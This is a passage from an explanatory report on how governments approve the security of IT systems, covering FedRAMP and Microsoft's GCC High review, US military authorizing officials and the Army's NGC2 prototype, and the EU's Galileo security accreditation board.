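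CMS handled the approval of HealthCare.gov much as he recommends. The security officer gave independent advice, the head of the agency weighed it against the mission, and the site opened over the officer's objection. His proposal would spare security staff the pressure to sign by taking away their power to refuse. The alternative is to let them keep that power and protect them. At Veterans Affairs, that would have meant that the officials pressing for a signature could not affect the security staff's jobs.

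## FedRAMP: one central review for many agencies

Federal agencies rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and many agencies rent the same services. If each agency tested Microsoft's email service before using it, dozens of teams would repeat the same work. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews a cloud service once and shares the results. Every agency still decides for itself whether to use the service.

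### Why the government created FedRAMP

When an agency uses a cloud service, its data is stored on a company's machines, and the agency can no longer inspect the building or interview the administrators whenever it likes. In 2010, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring agencies to move to the cloud where feasible, because it expected rented computing to be cheaper and quicker to buy. At first each agency vetted cloud services on its own, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal rules differently, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

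OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 under the slogan "do once, use many times". The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) lists the programme's goals as adequate safeguards, less duplicated work and faster purchasing.

OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP but did little to check that they did. In 2019, fifteen agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were using a total of 247 cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, 90 of them at a single agency, HSToday reported. GAO found for its 2024 report that nine agencies were still using such services.

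### From the vendor's assessor to the agency's signature

Under the traditional procedure, a vendor finds an agency that wants its service and will sponsor it. The vendor implements FedRAMP's standard safeguards and hires an accredited assessor, a private firm that meets the programme's criteria for testing cloud services. The sponsoring agency reviews the assessor's report and the vendor's documents, and authorizes the service for its own use if it accepts the risk. FedRAMP's central office then does a final review of the package. If the service passes, FedRAMP lists it as authorized in an online marketplace where other agencies can find it.

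The central reviewers check whether the package explains how the service protects data and whether the evidence supports the explanation. They might ask for a diagram of an email's route between servers to see whether the vendor encrypts the email the whole way.

The vendor chooses and pays the assessor, as vendors do with the commercial laboratories that test security products. To reduce this conflict of interest, FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they would not put in their official reports. People who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that the practice exposed problems the government might otherwise have missed but also undermined the idea of an independent assessor. GSA says the correct process is to record such problems as formal findings.

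An agency has to sign its own authorization because FISMA holds the agency's head responsible for its information, and because FedRAMP's review covers only the vendor's part of the system. Suppose the agency in the benefits database example moves that database to an authorized cloud service. The FedRAMP package can show how the vendor encrypts its disks, but not whether the agency closes the accounts of caseworkers who leave.

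The procedure was expensive. Agencies and vendors estimated for GAO that a single authorization cost anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, though their methods of calculation differed. Vendors had trouble finding sponsors, and agencies said they lacked the staff and money to sponsor them.

### The Joint Authorization Board and the 2022 act

Until 2024 a vendor could also apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board set FedRAMP's standard safeguards and the criteria for accrediting assessors. It also reviewed some services itself, choosing them partly by how many agencies already used them.

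The board was the closest FedRAMP came to having a central approver. But its authorization was only provisional, and its three officials could not accept risk for other agencies. An agency that relied on the board's review still had to sign its own authorization.

In December 2022 Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which gave the programme a basis in law and created a new FedRAMP Board to replace the old one. The new board's duties, according to the text on GovInfo, include updating the security requirements and overseeing how agencies apply them. The old board stopped work before the government had another way to handle its cases, which stranded vendors that had already paid for assessments.

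The act also requires agencies to presume that the assessment and other materials in a FedRAMP package are adequate for their own authorization, according to Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023). An agency now needs a reason to repeat the tests, which it could previously do out of caution. It can add security requirements if it shows a clear need, as PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3613* explains. The presumption covers only the evidence, so an agency can still refuse the service.

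The act defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service has completed the process or received the board's provisional approval. In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its own decisions certifications. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates To Authorization Process* (2026) says the new labels FedRAMP had proposed were meant to distinguish its decisions more clearly from an agency's authorization to operate.

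### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft office services, including email and the Teams meeting software, for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorized GCC High in December 2024 even though FedRAMP's reviewers had said they could not judge the system's overall security. ProPublica reconstructed the decision from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

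The Justice Department sponsored the service. After an assessor hired by Microsoft tested it, the department did its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where along the route it encrypted the data. The reviewers so couldn't check whether messages were protected at every step, and they never moved on to the other services. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

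John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that something was always missing because the government had no standard for the diagrams. Microsoft also said it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had found other ways to share the information. The lack of a standard could explain a few failed attempts, but it explains years of them less well, because FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the detail it wanted.

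According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have led to the loss of its accreditation.

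In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions. He told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted an authorization. That summer Chinese state hackers had stolen senior officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized. Conrad believed the White House would support his decision.

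Microsoft and the Justice Department met with FedRAMP that December. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the reviews the department and the assessor had already done. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted an assessor it had approved, it should have raised that with the assessor. The assessor may have been at fault, but FedRAMP could not catch mistakes in the earlier reviews if it had to accept their findings.

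Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, took Microsoft's side and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. She had won praise for modernising the department's technology, and if a serious breach had occurred without FedRAMP's approval in place, she would have taken most of the blame. Microsoft hired her in 2025. It said her hiring was unconnected to the GCC High decisions and that she stood by her evaluation.

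Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. They set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence, but finished reviewing only the email and Teams services. They found basic problems in how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how promptly it fixed them, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft said it never received this feedback.

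The same team recommended approval. It wrote in its summary that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and judged that approval with conditions and continued oversight was better value. FedRAMP issued the authorization on 26 December, with a cover report in which it listed the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but it defended the programme and said oversight had strengthened since 2020.

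The reviewers' findings left open whether GCC High was secure. As with HealthCare.gov, the government approved the system without enough evidence to know. In 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service its sensitive cloud systems, including GCC High. The department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver, and Microsoft's written security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

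### Refusing a service that agencies already use

FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High while the review continued, so a refusal became more disruptive with each new customer. In the spring of 2020 a refusal would mainly have disrupted the Justice Department. By late 2024 other agencies and defence companies such as Boeing also relied on the service. Pentagon officials had begun calling about the delay, because the Pentagon required its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards. FedRAMP had helped the service spread by listing it as "in process" on its marketplace, which buyers took as a good sign.

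Apart from any political pressure, agencies' dependence on a service changes which decision is right. In the earlier invented example, a $10m benefit and a $500m breach gave a break-even breach risk of 2%. If agencies already use the service and leaving would cost them $20m, approval also saves that money, and the break-even risk rises to 6% ($30m ÷ $500m). A service with a 5% risk, which the approver should have refused at the start, is now worth approving.

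A vendor who understands this has a reason to win customers before answering reviewers' questions. ProPublica's reporting does not show that Microsoft planned to do this, and the company complained that the slow review was hurting its sales. But it could keep selling GCC High during the review, which lasted more than four years, so it was under less pressure to produce the diagrams than a vendor with no customers would have been.

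FedRAMP could avoid the trap by banning any use before its review ends. But when reviews took a year or more, a ban would have kept agencies on older, possibly worse systems. The Justice Department, for example, considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. A less drastic rule would let existing customers stay but bar new ones once a vendor misses a deadline for submitting evidence. Refusal would then remain practical, because the number of dependent agencies would stop growing.

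### What a shared review can find

The GCC High case also supports central review. The Justice Department, which had its own security staff, had found the package acceptable, but FedRAMP's reviewers noticed what was missing because they had seen packages from Microsoft's competitors. According to the reviewer, the assessors also confided in them. A small agency reviewing its first large cloud service would have had no similar packages to compare, and could hardly have spared 480 hours.

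GAO found shortcomings in agencies' own reviews in 2019, and almost half of 24 agencies told it that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. That improvement is self-reported, but it is consistent with what happened at the Justice Department. A central office should also have more leverage, since a vendor can more easily ignore one small agency than risk losing the whole federal market. FedRAMP lost much of that leverage over GCC High when a major customer sided with the vendor.

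A mistake in the central review affects more agencies, though, because every agency must presume that the package is adequate. FedRAMP's warning about GCC High was useful only to agencies with people who could read the package and question Microsoft, and many agencies lack such people. In June, Edwards (2026) reported in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* that auditors had urged the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services.

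### Faster reviews and FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP (2025) said that in late 2024 it was "a program operating in crisis". It had authorized little more than 350 services in 13 years, nearly 90 more were waiting, and a final review could take more than a year. Waterman said the programme then had over 80 staff but fewer than 20 working on assessments (Federal News Network, *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort*, 2026). He moved almost everyone to final reviews, and they cleared the backlog within six months.

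In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP authorized 131 services through the traditional process and 13 through a new one. The average final review now takes less than 30 days. The programme lost more than 50 employees while doing this work. MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New ‘FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service’ for 2026* (2026) reported that the programme had 28 employees left that September and aimed for about 43 in the next fiscal year. ProPublica put the programme's yearly budget at $10m, the lowest in a decade.

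Reviews sped up partly because FedRAMP used its staff better, but the reviewers' task also changed. The FedRAMP Board let them concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to remove all risk. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The White House's 2024 policy had called for experts who could validate vendors' claims. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the policy, said the public expects more than paper-pushing. Former staff called the programme a rubber stamp. The number of authorizations cannot resolve that dispute, because reviewers can clear a backlog whether or not they review carefully.

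FedRAMP announced the new process, called 20x, in March 2025. Vendors use measured results, called Key Security Indicators, to show that their safeguards work, and software checks many of these results automatically. This replaces much of the long written description that the older process required. Automated checks can run continually, so they should catch a change that a yearly assessment would miss. But they cover only what someone has decided to measure, and it is unclear whether they would have revealed the gaps in Microsoft's account of its encryption.

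FedRAMP made 20x widely available in the summer of 2026 and replaced the low, moderate and high impact levels with classes A (the entry level) through D. It will stop accepting applications under the old process in June 2027 and plans to end existing authorizations under that process by December 2028, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026).

AI companies are among the first users. In the autumn of 2026, the AI search company Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification, roughly the old moderate level. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, also counted seven Class A certifications. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 more products, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process.

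A vendor needs no agency sponsor under 20x, so FedRAMP can finish its review before any agency depends on the service. That would remove the main difficulty in the GCC High case, provided agencies wait for the result. In July 2026, Veterans Affairs said that a cloud vendor does not need an existing certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A contract does not give the vendor permission to operate, but an agency that has already chosen a vendor has a reason to want it approved.

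Outsiders will also find it harder to see such dependence grow. According to the changelog of FedRAMP (2026), in July the marketplace stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse each authorization. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this properly.

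## The US military today: approvers separate from programme managers

In the US military, an authorizing official can refuse a system, whereas FedRAMP's reviewers can only warn an agency about a cloud service. The authorizing official and the manager building the system report to different senior officials, but both work for the same Secretary. The military is therefore a good example of how independent an approver can be inside one organisation.

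### Two chains of command

The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates approvals to the military services and combatant commands, which appoint authorizing officials for particular missions or technologies. Programme managers answer to the under secretary for acquisition, who oversees the buying and development of systems. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) writes that the Pentagon separates authorizing officials from programme managers so that cost and schedule do not override security. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, wrote the study as a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

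A programme manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot order the approver to sign. The approver is also not responsible for the programme's budget, so they can demand an expensive repair without having to find the money.

Approvers are less clearly independent of the people who will use the system. In the 1990s the approver was usually an operational commander. Today many approvers are generals or senior civilians who cover one field, such as aircraft or logistics, and they may share their colleagues' desire for new software.

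The approvers' and programme managers' chains of command also meet at the top, under Secretary Pete Hegseth. In January 2026 he said that the Pentagon now treated barriers in approvals, testing and contracting as "operational risks". An approver who wants to hold back a system knows that the head of the department has called for speed.

Systems that hold compartmented intelligence usually need a second approval, from an official who answers to the intelligence agencies' chief information officer. Some military approvers are authorised to give both. Otherwise the programme manager has to satisfy two officials who work under different rules.

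### What approvers lose by waiting

Carroll argues that military approvers have too little reason to hurry. She drew on government documents, academic papers, testimony, news reports and the experiences of approvers, programme managers and contractors. She summarised the incentives of four groups, roughly as follows:

| Role | Answers to | What the job rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Chief information officer | Preventing breaches, which favours familiar technology |
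| Programme manager | Under secretary for acquisition | Delivering visible features on time and within budget |
| Contractor | Depends on the contract | Delivering the features in the contract without relying much on others |
| Shared IT services, such as firewalls and log-in systems | Depends on the contract | Keeping systems standard and stable, usually for established programmes |

According to Carroll, nobody can hold an approver accountable for the consequences of a delay, even when the delay keeps an important system from troops. The overcautious approver in the earlier invented example has the same incentives.

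Carroll's most alarming evidence is a former intelligence officer's belief that civilians died because software fixes were waiting for approval. She quotes this from a podcast interview with Bryon Kroger of Rise8, a software company that promotes faster approvals. She doesn't give enough detail about the incident for anyone to check the claim, and says only that the deaths "may have been preventable".

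*Recommendations for Improving Agility in Risk Management* (Odell, DePuy and colleagues, 2017), the Institute for Defense Analyses study that proposed a bypass for urgent systems, describes a better documented case. In March 2017 the Pentagon accepted an urgent request from the field. Acceptance took 14 days, buying, developing and testing the equipment took another 72, and the security approval then took more than 210. The team wrote a 600-page package and had to redo it three times, once because of a change in formatting. The process cost an estimated six times as much as the equipment, and the resulting approval covered only one installation, although the military expected to use the equipment at several.

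The formatting change probably made no one safer. But Odell and colleagues chose the case to illustrate delay, so it doesn't show how long approvals usually take. Carroll looked for official figures on how long the whole process or any stage of it takes, and found none. People also measure approval times from different points. Programme managers count from when the contract is awarded, approvers from when they receive a complete package, and contractors from the day they learn what the approver wants. Without comparable figures, nobody can show that separate approvers are slower than owners who approve their own systems.

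*Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026), written by former officials including a former Marine Corps approver, defends the approver's role. It rejects the picture of the approver as a "roadblock" and describes an executive responsible for keeping critical systems safe in contested environments. An approver who takes that view will also consider the harm from delivering a system late, but the incentives in Carroll's table do little to encourage approvers to do so.

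### How much of the delay comes from separation

Much of the delay that Carroll describes happens before an approver has anything to decide. In her hypothetical example, a programme manager wants to supply a swarm of AI-enabled drones to the Air Force, Army and Navy. The manager spends months looking for an approver with the right authority, then weeks or months getting access to the websites that hold the approvers' forms. At least one real programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

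Carroll also cites an internal survey by an unnamed cybersecurity firm that had assessed systems for several federal organisations. It covered 20 projects, the longest of which took 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to websites. Unclear or inaccessible expectations contributed to the delay in every project that took over a year. The firm may have worked on unusually difficult projects, but the complaints are mostly about approvers not publishing their requirements. The Pentagon could fix that without giving programme managers the approval decision.

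Carroll says approvals can be faster in the intelligence agencies than in the military because a programme there deals with one approving organisation and one process, and shared services have stable funding. If so, the military's slowness may be due more to the number of approvers than to whom they answer to.

A shortage of expertise also slows approvals. An approver may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Few assessors understand all three of the software, the likely attackers and the mission, and some ask cloud programmes for documents about physical hardware that don't apply to a cloud service. An approver who can't judge the technology may judge the paperwork instead, so a familiar-looking package gets through more easily whether or not the system is secure.

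Some caution is reasonable, however. In Carroll's hypothetical case, the approver insists on several hundred safeguards before launch because the programme might stop working on security once the system is approved. FedRAMP's trouble with Microsoft shows why an approver might worry about losing leverage after people start using a system. But the demand also prevents the manager from releasing a useful early version and improving it.

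### Shopping for an approver

A programme manager who cannot overrule an approver may be able to choose a different one, which Carroll calls "authorizing official shopping". The Department of the Air Force alone had more than two dozen approvers, according to a 2019 checklist she cites, though the number may have changed since. Their fields overlap, so software that monitors buildings on an air base might fall under the approver for civil engineering, the approver for security forces, or both.

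The military has no central directory of approvers, and most approvers are busy, so programme managers ask around for one who has time. In the process, they learn which approvers have a reputation for wanting less paperwork or assessing risk less strictly. Carroll gives no figures for how often managers pick an approver for leniency, and some may take the only one available.

Shopping for an approver weakens the separation even if every approver is honest. Suppose 25 officials could plausibly approve a system and 24 would refuse. A manager who finds the 25th gets a signature from outside the programme's chain of command, but the decision still reflects the manager's choice of approver. The factories in Gujarat also chose their auditors, but they paid them too. A military approver with a long queue gains nothing by attracting another system, and so has less reason than those auditors to become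 lenient.

Carroll wants the Pentagon to publish each approver's area of authority and the most important safeguards. A directory of approvers would save honest managers months, but it would also give managers looking for a lenient approver more names to try. Common minimum safeguards would help by narrowing the differences between approvers. A central office that assigned each system to an approver, as Gujarat assigned auditors, would address the problem more directly.

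### The Army memo

In 2025 the Army was developing Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, a network to give commanders live data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, had a $100m contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

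On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army chief information officer's office, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat the prototype, for which he was the authorizing official, as "very high risk". He thought it likely that an enemy could get into the system and stay there unnoticed, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

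Any authorized user could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, which was the danger Ware's task force had studied in 1970. The system also kept no log of what users did, so investigators would have had no such record to check after a theft. They would have had one in the invented benefits database, even though nobody read its logs at the time.

The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed review. Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

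The Army said it had already mitigated the problems. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That could be true even if the whole system was insecure, since the published counts of flaws concern outside applications.

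The Army's defence is plausible, because finding flaws is one purpose of a prototype and a leak during an exercise would usually do less harm than one in a war. But missing access controls and logs are basic faults, and an enemy who got into the prototype might have kept access as the system grew.

Chiulli's position seems to have let him be blunt about a system the Army wanted quickly. BNN Bloomberg's report describes a warning, not a refusal, so the case doesn't show whether he could have stopped the project. His superior also had considerable influence over how the Army responded. The warning doesn't seem to have ended Chiulli's career, because the Army later listed him as acting chief information officer, Garciga's old post.

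The public learned of the memo only because Breaking Defense, a military news site, obtained it. In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress was considering withholding half the programme's money until it had proof that the system worked. The programme went ahead. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Anduril, with Palantir as its partner, won the first major contract beyond the prototype in June 2026.

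By August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously, and officials said every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, had also assessed the system alongside its tests over the previous year, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If these measures work as described, they address Chiulli's complaint about unexamined applications. But the description comes from the Army, which called the system "ready to scale" that same month in its *Army leaders*.

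### Approving a team instead of each version

A significant change to an approved system can put the programme back in the queue for approval, but nobody has defined "significant" precisely. Carroll describes a fictional manager who must either release an update without approval and ask forgiveness later, or leave troops without a repair for months.

Under continuous authorization, the approver examines how a team writes, tests and releases its software. Once the approver is satisfied, the team can release updates without seeking approval for each one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began working this way in 2018, and in 2024 the Pentagon published criteria for all its organisations. To qualify, a programme has to monitor its safeguards constantly, defend actively against attacks, and build security checks into its development work. It still needs an initial approval, which the reform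 does not make easier to get.

Kroger (2026), in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, argues that refusing an imperfect update can leave a worse version in use. If the current system has 100 vulnerabilities and the new version has 90, he would release the new version. That is sensible if all 90 were among the original 100. But an update can introduce a flaw more serious than those it removes, so somebody has to examine the flaws as well as count them.

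Continuous authorization moves many small decisions from the approver to the programme's own team. The approver can still withdraw permission, but needs to know when to do so. If the programme's staff choose what to monitor and can edit the results, the approver has an even less independent view than before. Continuous authorization could give more independent oversight than a large package every three years if the approver has direct access to the data and can order surprise tests. Kroger wants technical assessors to work inside development teams, where they would understand the software better but might find it harder to criticise their colleagues.

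### The 2025 Construct and the law on delays

On 24 September 2025, nineteen days after Chiulli's memo, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of NIST's framework. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, said the old system relied too much on checklists and manual work. The Construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard (when automated monitoring begins) and operations. Its ten principles include automation, a focus on the most important safeguards, and reuse of earlier assessments.

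Georgianna Shea, a technologist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's replacement for its risk management framework looked like existing processes under a new name (*DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, 2025). In February 2026 the Pentagon had still not released the detailed update, according to Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026). *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software* (Vance, 2026) reports that the chief information officer issued an instruction in September meant to speed up mission software. It is too early to judge the results.

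None of the announced phases or principles changes whom approvers answer to. But the Construct may give more power to the teams that watch military networks for attacks, because they could act as watch officers and disconnect a system at once. OPM's inspector general had no such power when that agency's approvals lapsed. Shea worries that a watch officer might cut off something vital during an operation. Carroll describes a similar risk when security teams control applications they do not understand. A watch officer would need a quick way to ask the commander what depends on the system, without having to get the commander's permission in every emergency.

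Congress dealt with the approvers' incentives in section 1521 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. The law requires deadlines for approvals, written reasons for delays, and a way for programmes to appeal when an approval stalls. The Pentagon must also report to Congress twice a year on its decisions, its refusals and the qualifications of its approval staff. Carroll considers section 1521 the only reform so far that changes what approvers are accountable for. The section does not cover the intelligence agencies' approvers, so a system that also needs their approval could still be left waiting for it.

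Holding approvers accountable for delays could correct their excessive caution while leaving the decision with them. But late approvals are easier to count than bad ones, which may cause no visible harm for years, so an approver whom Congress watches only for lateness may start approving systems too readily. It also matters who hears the appeals, because a superior in the chief information officer's chain could hurry the approver and still put security first, whereas an acquisition official would bring back the pressure that the Pentagon separated the two chains to avoid.

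### One approval for every service

An Air Force approval does not automatically let the Army use the same system. The Army's approver can reuse the evidence, but may refuse approval if the documents are incomplete or the risk seems too high. In Carroll's fictional example, an Army approver rejects an Air Force package partly because of its format, and the manager has to build another. The Pentagon encourages reuse, and a 2024 law required it to write a policy making officials accept security analysis from other parts of the military. But approvers often can't search one another's files and have little to gain from trusting someone else's judgement.

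Carroll proposes that, for certain classes of system, all the services should accept a valid approval from any military or intelligence approver if the system meets a common list of critical safeguards. This would go further than FedRAMP, where each agency still decides for itself.

The proposal would have spared the 2017 team from seeking a new approval for every installation, but it would also make approver shopping much more dangerous. Even if 24 out of 25 approvers would refuse a system, the one willing to sign could admit it to every service, and an Army approver who saw a problem could no longer simply decline. The Pentagon would need to assign approvers centrally before adopting the proposal.

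Carroll's argument is also in tension with her explanation that an approval covers people and procedures as well as software. Drones that are safe enough at a guarded air base may be too risky for an Army unit near the front, where an enemy could capture a control terminal. A compromise would be to accept the first approval for the software and require a short local check of how the new unit will use it.

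Carroll would rely on AI systems that, under human supervision, continually attack the software to find its weaknesses. She suggests paying for them through a fixed percentage of programme budgets or a separate line in each programme's estimate. The percentage would protect the testers better if a central office held the money, because a programme manager who controls the testing budget can spend less on finding embarrassing flaws. In a related area, the Pentagon moved away from outside testing in July 2026, when it suspended a plan to require third-party certification of contractors' cybersecurity and kept self-assessment during a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

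Carroll accepts that some systems are too dangerous for a shared approval. Her "no list" would exclude nuclear command, control and communications; nuclear submarines; new piloted fighters; and some older systems. She thinks repairing flaws after launch can be less risky than waiting when the military can update software in the field, but a failure in nuclear command might leave no chance to repair anything. Approvers would have to argue for putting a system on the list, so any system that nobody had thought to exclude would spread with only one approver's signature.

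## Other arrangements: the European Galileo board, Australia's top-secret rule and Britain's end to accreditation

American officials who approve a system usually work for the department that wants it. The European Union gives the decision on its satellites to a board where the organisations that build and run the satellites have no vote. Australia sends only its top-secret systems to an outside approver. Britain used to have separate officials called accreditors but now leaves the risk with the team that delivers the system.

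### Who sits on the Galileo board

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system, like GPS. Anyone can use its open signal. A second, encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, is only for users whom governments authorise, for example in defence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for the programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) designs and develops the satellites, and the EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) runs the system.

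The EU set up the Security Accreditation Board in 2010 to approve its satellite navigation systems. Regulation (EU) 2021/696 extended the board's authority to the whole EU space programme, including the Copernicus Earth observation satellites. Each member state has one representative, as do the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, but only the member states vote. The board can invite people from the European Space Agency and from other departments of the EU Agency for the Space Programme as observers.

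The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs the support of at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This is called a qualified majority.

EUSPA's *Rules of Procedure of the European Union Space Programme Security Accreditation Board* (2025) let the member states discuss a decision in three stages. Everyone, including the Commission, attends the first. The member states then meet alone to try to agree, and everyone returns for the last stage before the board decides. The Commission can therefore explain the consequences of a refusal without seeing how each country reacts.

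The board makes about 200 decisions a year, according to EUSPA's *EU Space SAB*, but its rules require only three ordinary meetings. Many decisions presumably go through its "silence procedure", in which the chair circulates a draft and the board adopts it unless a member state objects in writing by a deadline. A single objection stops the procedure, so one careful official in a small country can force a discussion. But silence counts as approval even when an official was too busy to read the papers.

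### What the board approves

The board's approval is necessary for:

- every satellite launch
- running the systems, in each configuration and for each service
- running the ground stations
- connecting the EU's space systems to other systems
- letting a company develop or make sensitive equipment for the encrypted service.

Updates to a running system need approval too. National authorities accredit the sites on their own territory, and the board bases its decisions on theirs. A country could be lenient about a ground station that brings it jobs, but the board can send its own inspectors. The country has to admit them, under the supervision of its security authorities.

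The board also does much of its own testing. In *Challenges in Ensuring the Security of EU Space Programmes*, its chair, Bertrand (2025), lists attempts to break into buildings and computers, and audits of the chain of command from EU governments down to the satellites. The board therefore depends less on the programme's documents than FedRAMP's reviewers did when they asked Microsoft for diagrams. But a board may be slow to find fault with tests it ordered itself.

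### Independence inside the agency that runs Galileo

The board belongs to EUSPA, the agency that operates Galileo, so it looks like an internal approver, but the 2021 regulation tries to make it independent. Article 37 requires the board to decide "in a strictly independent manner" from the Commission, EUSPA's executive director and EUSPA's Administrative Board.

Other articles support this rule. Under Article 82, EUSPA has to keep accreditation staff apart from its other staff, and nobody who works for the board can hold another job in the agency at the same time. Article 83 gives the board's chair an employer's powers over these staff, so a manager who wants a launch approved does not decide these employees' promotions. The member states elect the chair from among their representatives for two-year terms, and only the board can dismiss the chair.

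The members come from national governments, which nominate them and presumably decide their careers. They must declare their financial and professional interests every year and stay out of any decision in which they have a conflict.

The board has less control over its money. It drafts its own work programme and states what staff and funds it needs. But EUSPA's executive director drafts the budget with help from the board's chair, and the Administrative Board draws up the estimates. The draft budget has to show accreditation spending separately, and the chair can attach a written comment. EUSPA could still underfund the board, but these two rules would make that hard to hide.

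If the board thinks someone is threatening its independence and EUSPA does not fix the problem, the Commission investigates and decides on a remedy. This is odd, because the Commission is responsible for the programme and is one of the bodies most likely to put pressure on the board. But it must report the outcome to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet.

The governments on the board have a stake in Galileo. They wanted the system, their armed forces can use its encrypted service, and some of their companies build parts of it. But an insecure system could also harm them, so they have reasons to care about both delay and danger. This puts them in a better position to judge than the overcautious approver in the earlier invented example. The regulation also requires the board to consider how its security measures would affect cost and schedule.

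### Who can overrule it

The regulation's articles on accreditation give nobody the power to reverse the board's decisions, including a refusal to approve a launch. The board sends its decisions to the Commission, which can warn the board about their consequences. If the Commission thinks a decision could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance, it must tell Parliament and the Council immediately. They could put political pressure on the board or eventually change the law.

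The regulation puts some pressure on the board to keep up with the programme. The board's accreditation schedule must fit the programme's phases, and its timetable must not hamper the programme's. An approver could easily read this as a reason to avoid late refusals. The regulation does not say what happens if the board runs out of time, so at present a launch would be unapproved if the board had not reached a decision.

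### Whether the board has ever said no

Neither Bertrand's lecture nor the agency's yearly report, EUSPA (2025), mentions a launch that the board refused. The board discusses classified information and sends summaries of its decisions to members and observers, so outsiders cannot count its refusals. But it has demanded changes and withheld approval while it waited for repairs.

In 2010 the board declared that the EU should not depend on other countries for critical parts of its system. It asked for Galileo's ground facilities to move to European territory, and the Council confirmed the request in 2011. Bertrand describes this as the EU "learning independence". This was a demanding condition for a new board, though it needed the support of the governments that sit on the board. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the EU also removed Galileo sites from Britain, the Falklands and Ascension Island,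 but Bertrand does not say whether the board required this.

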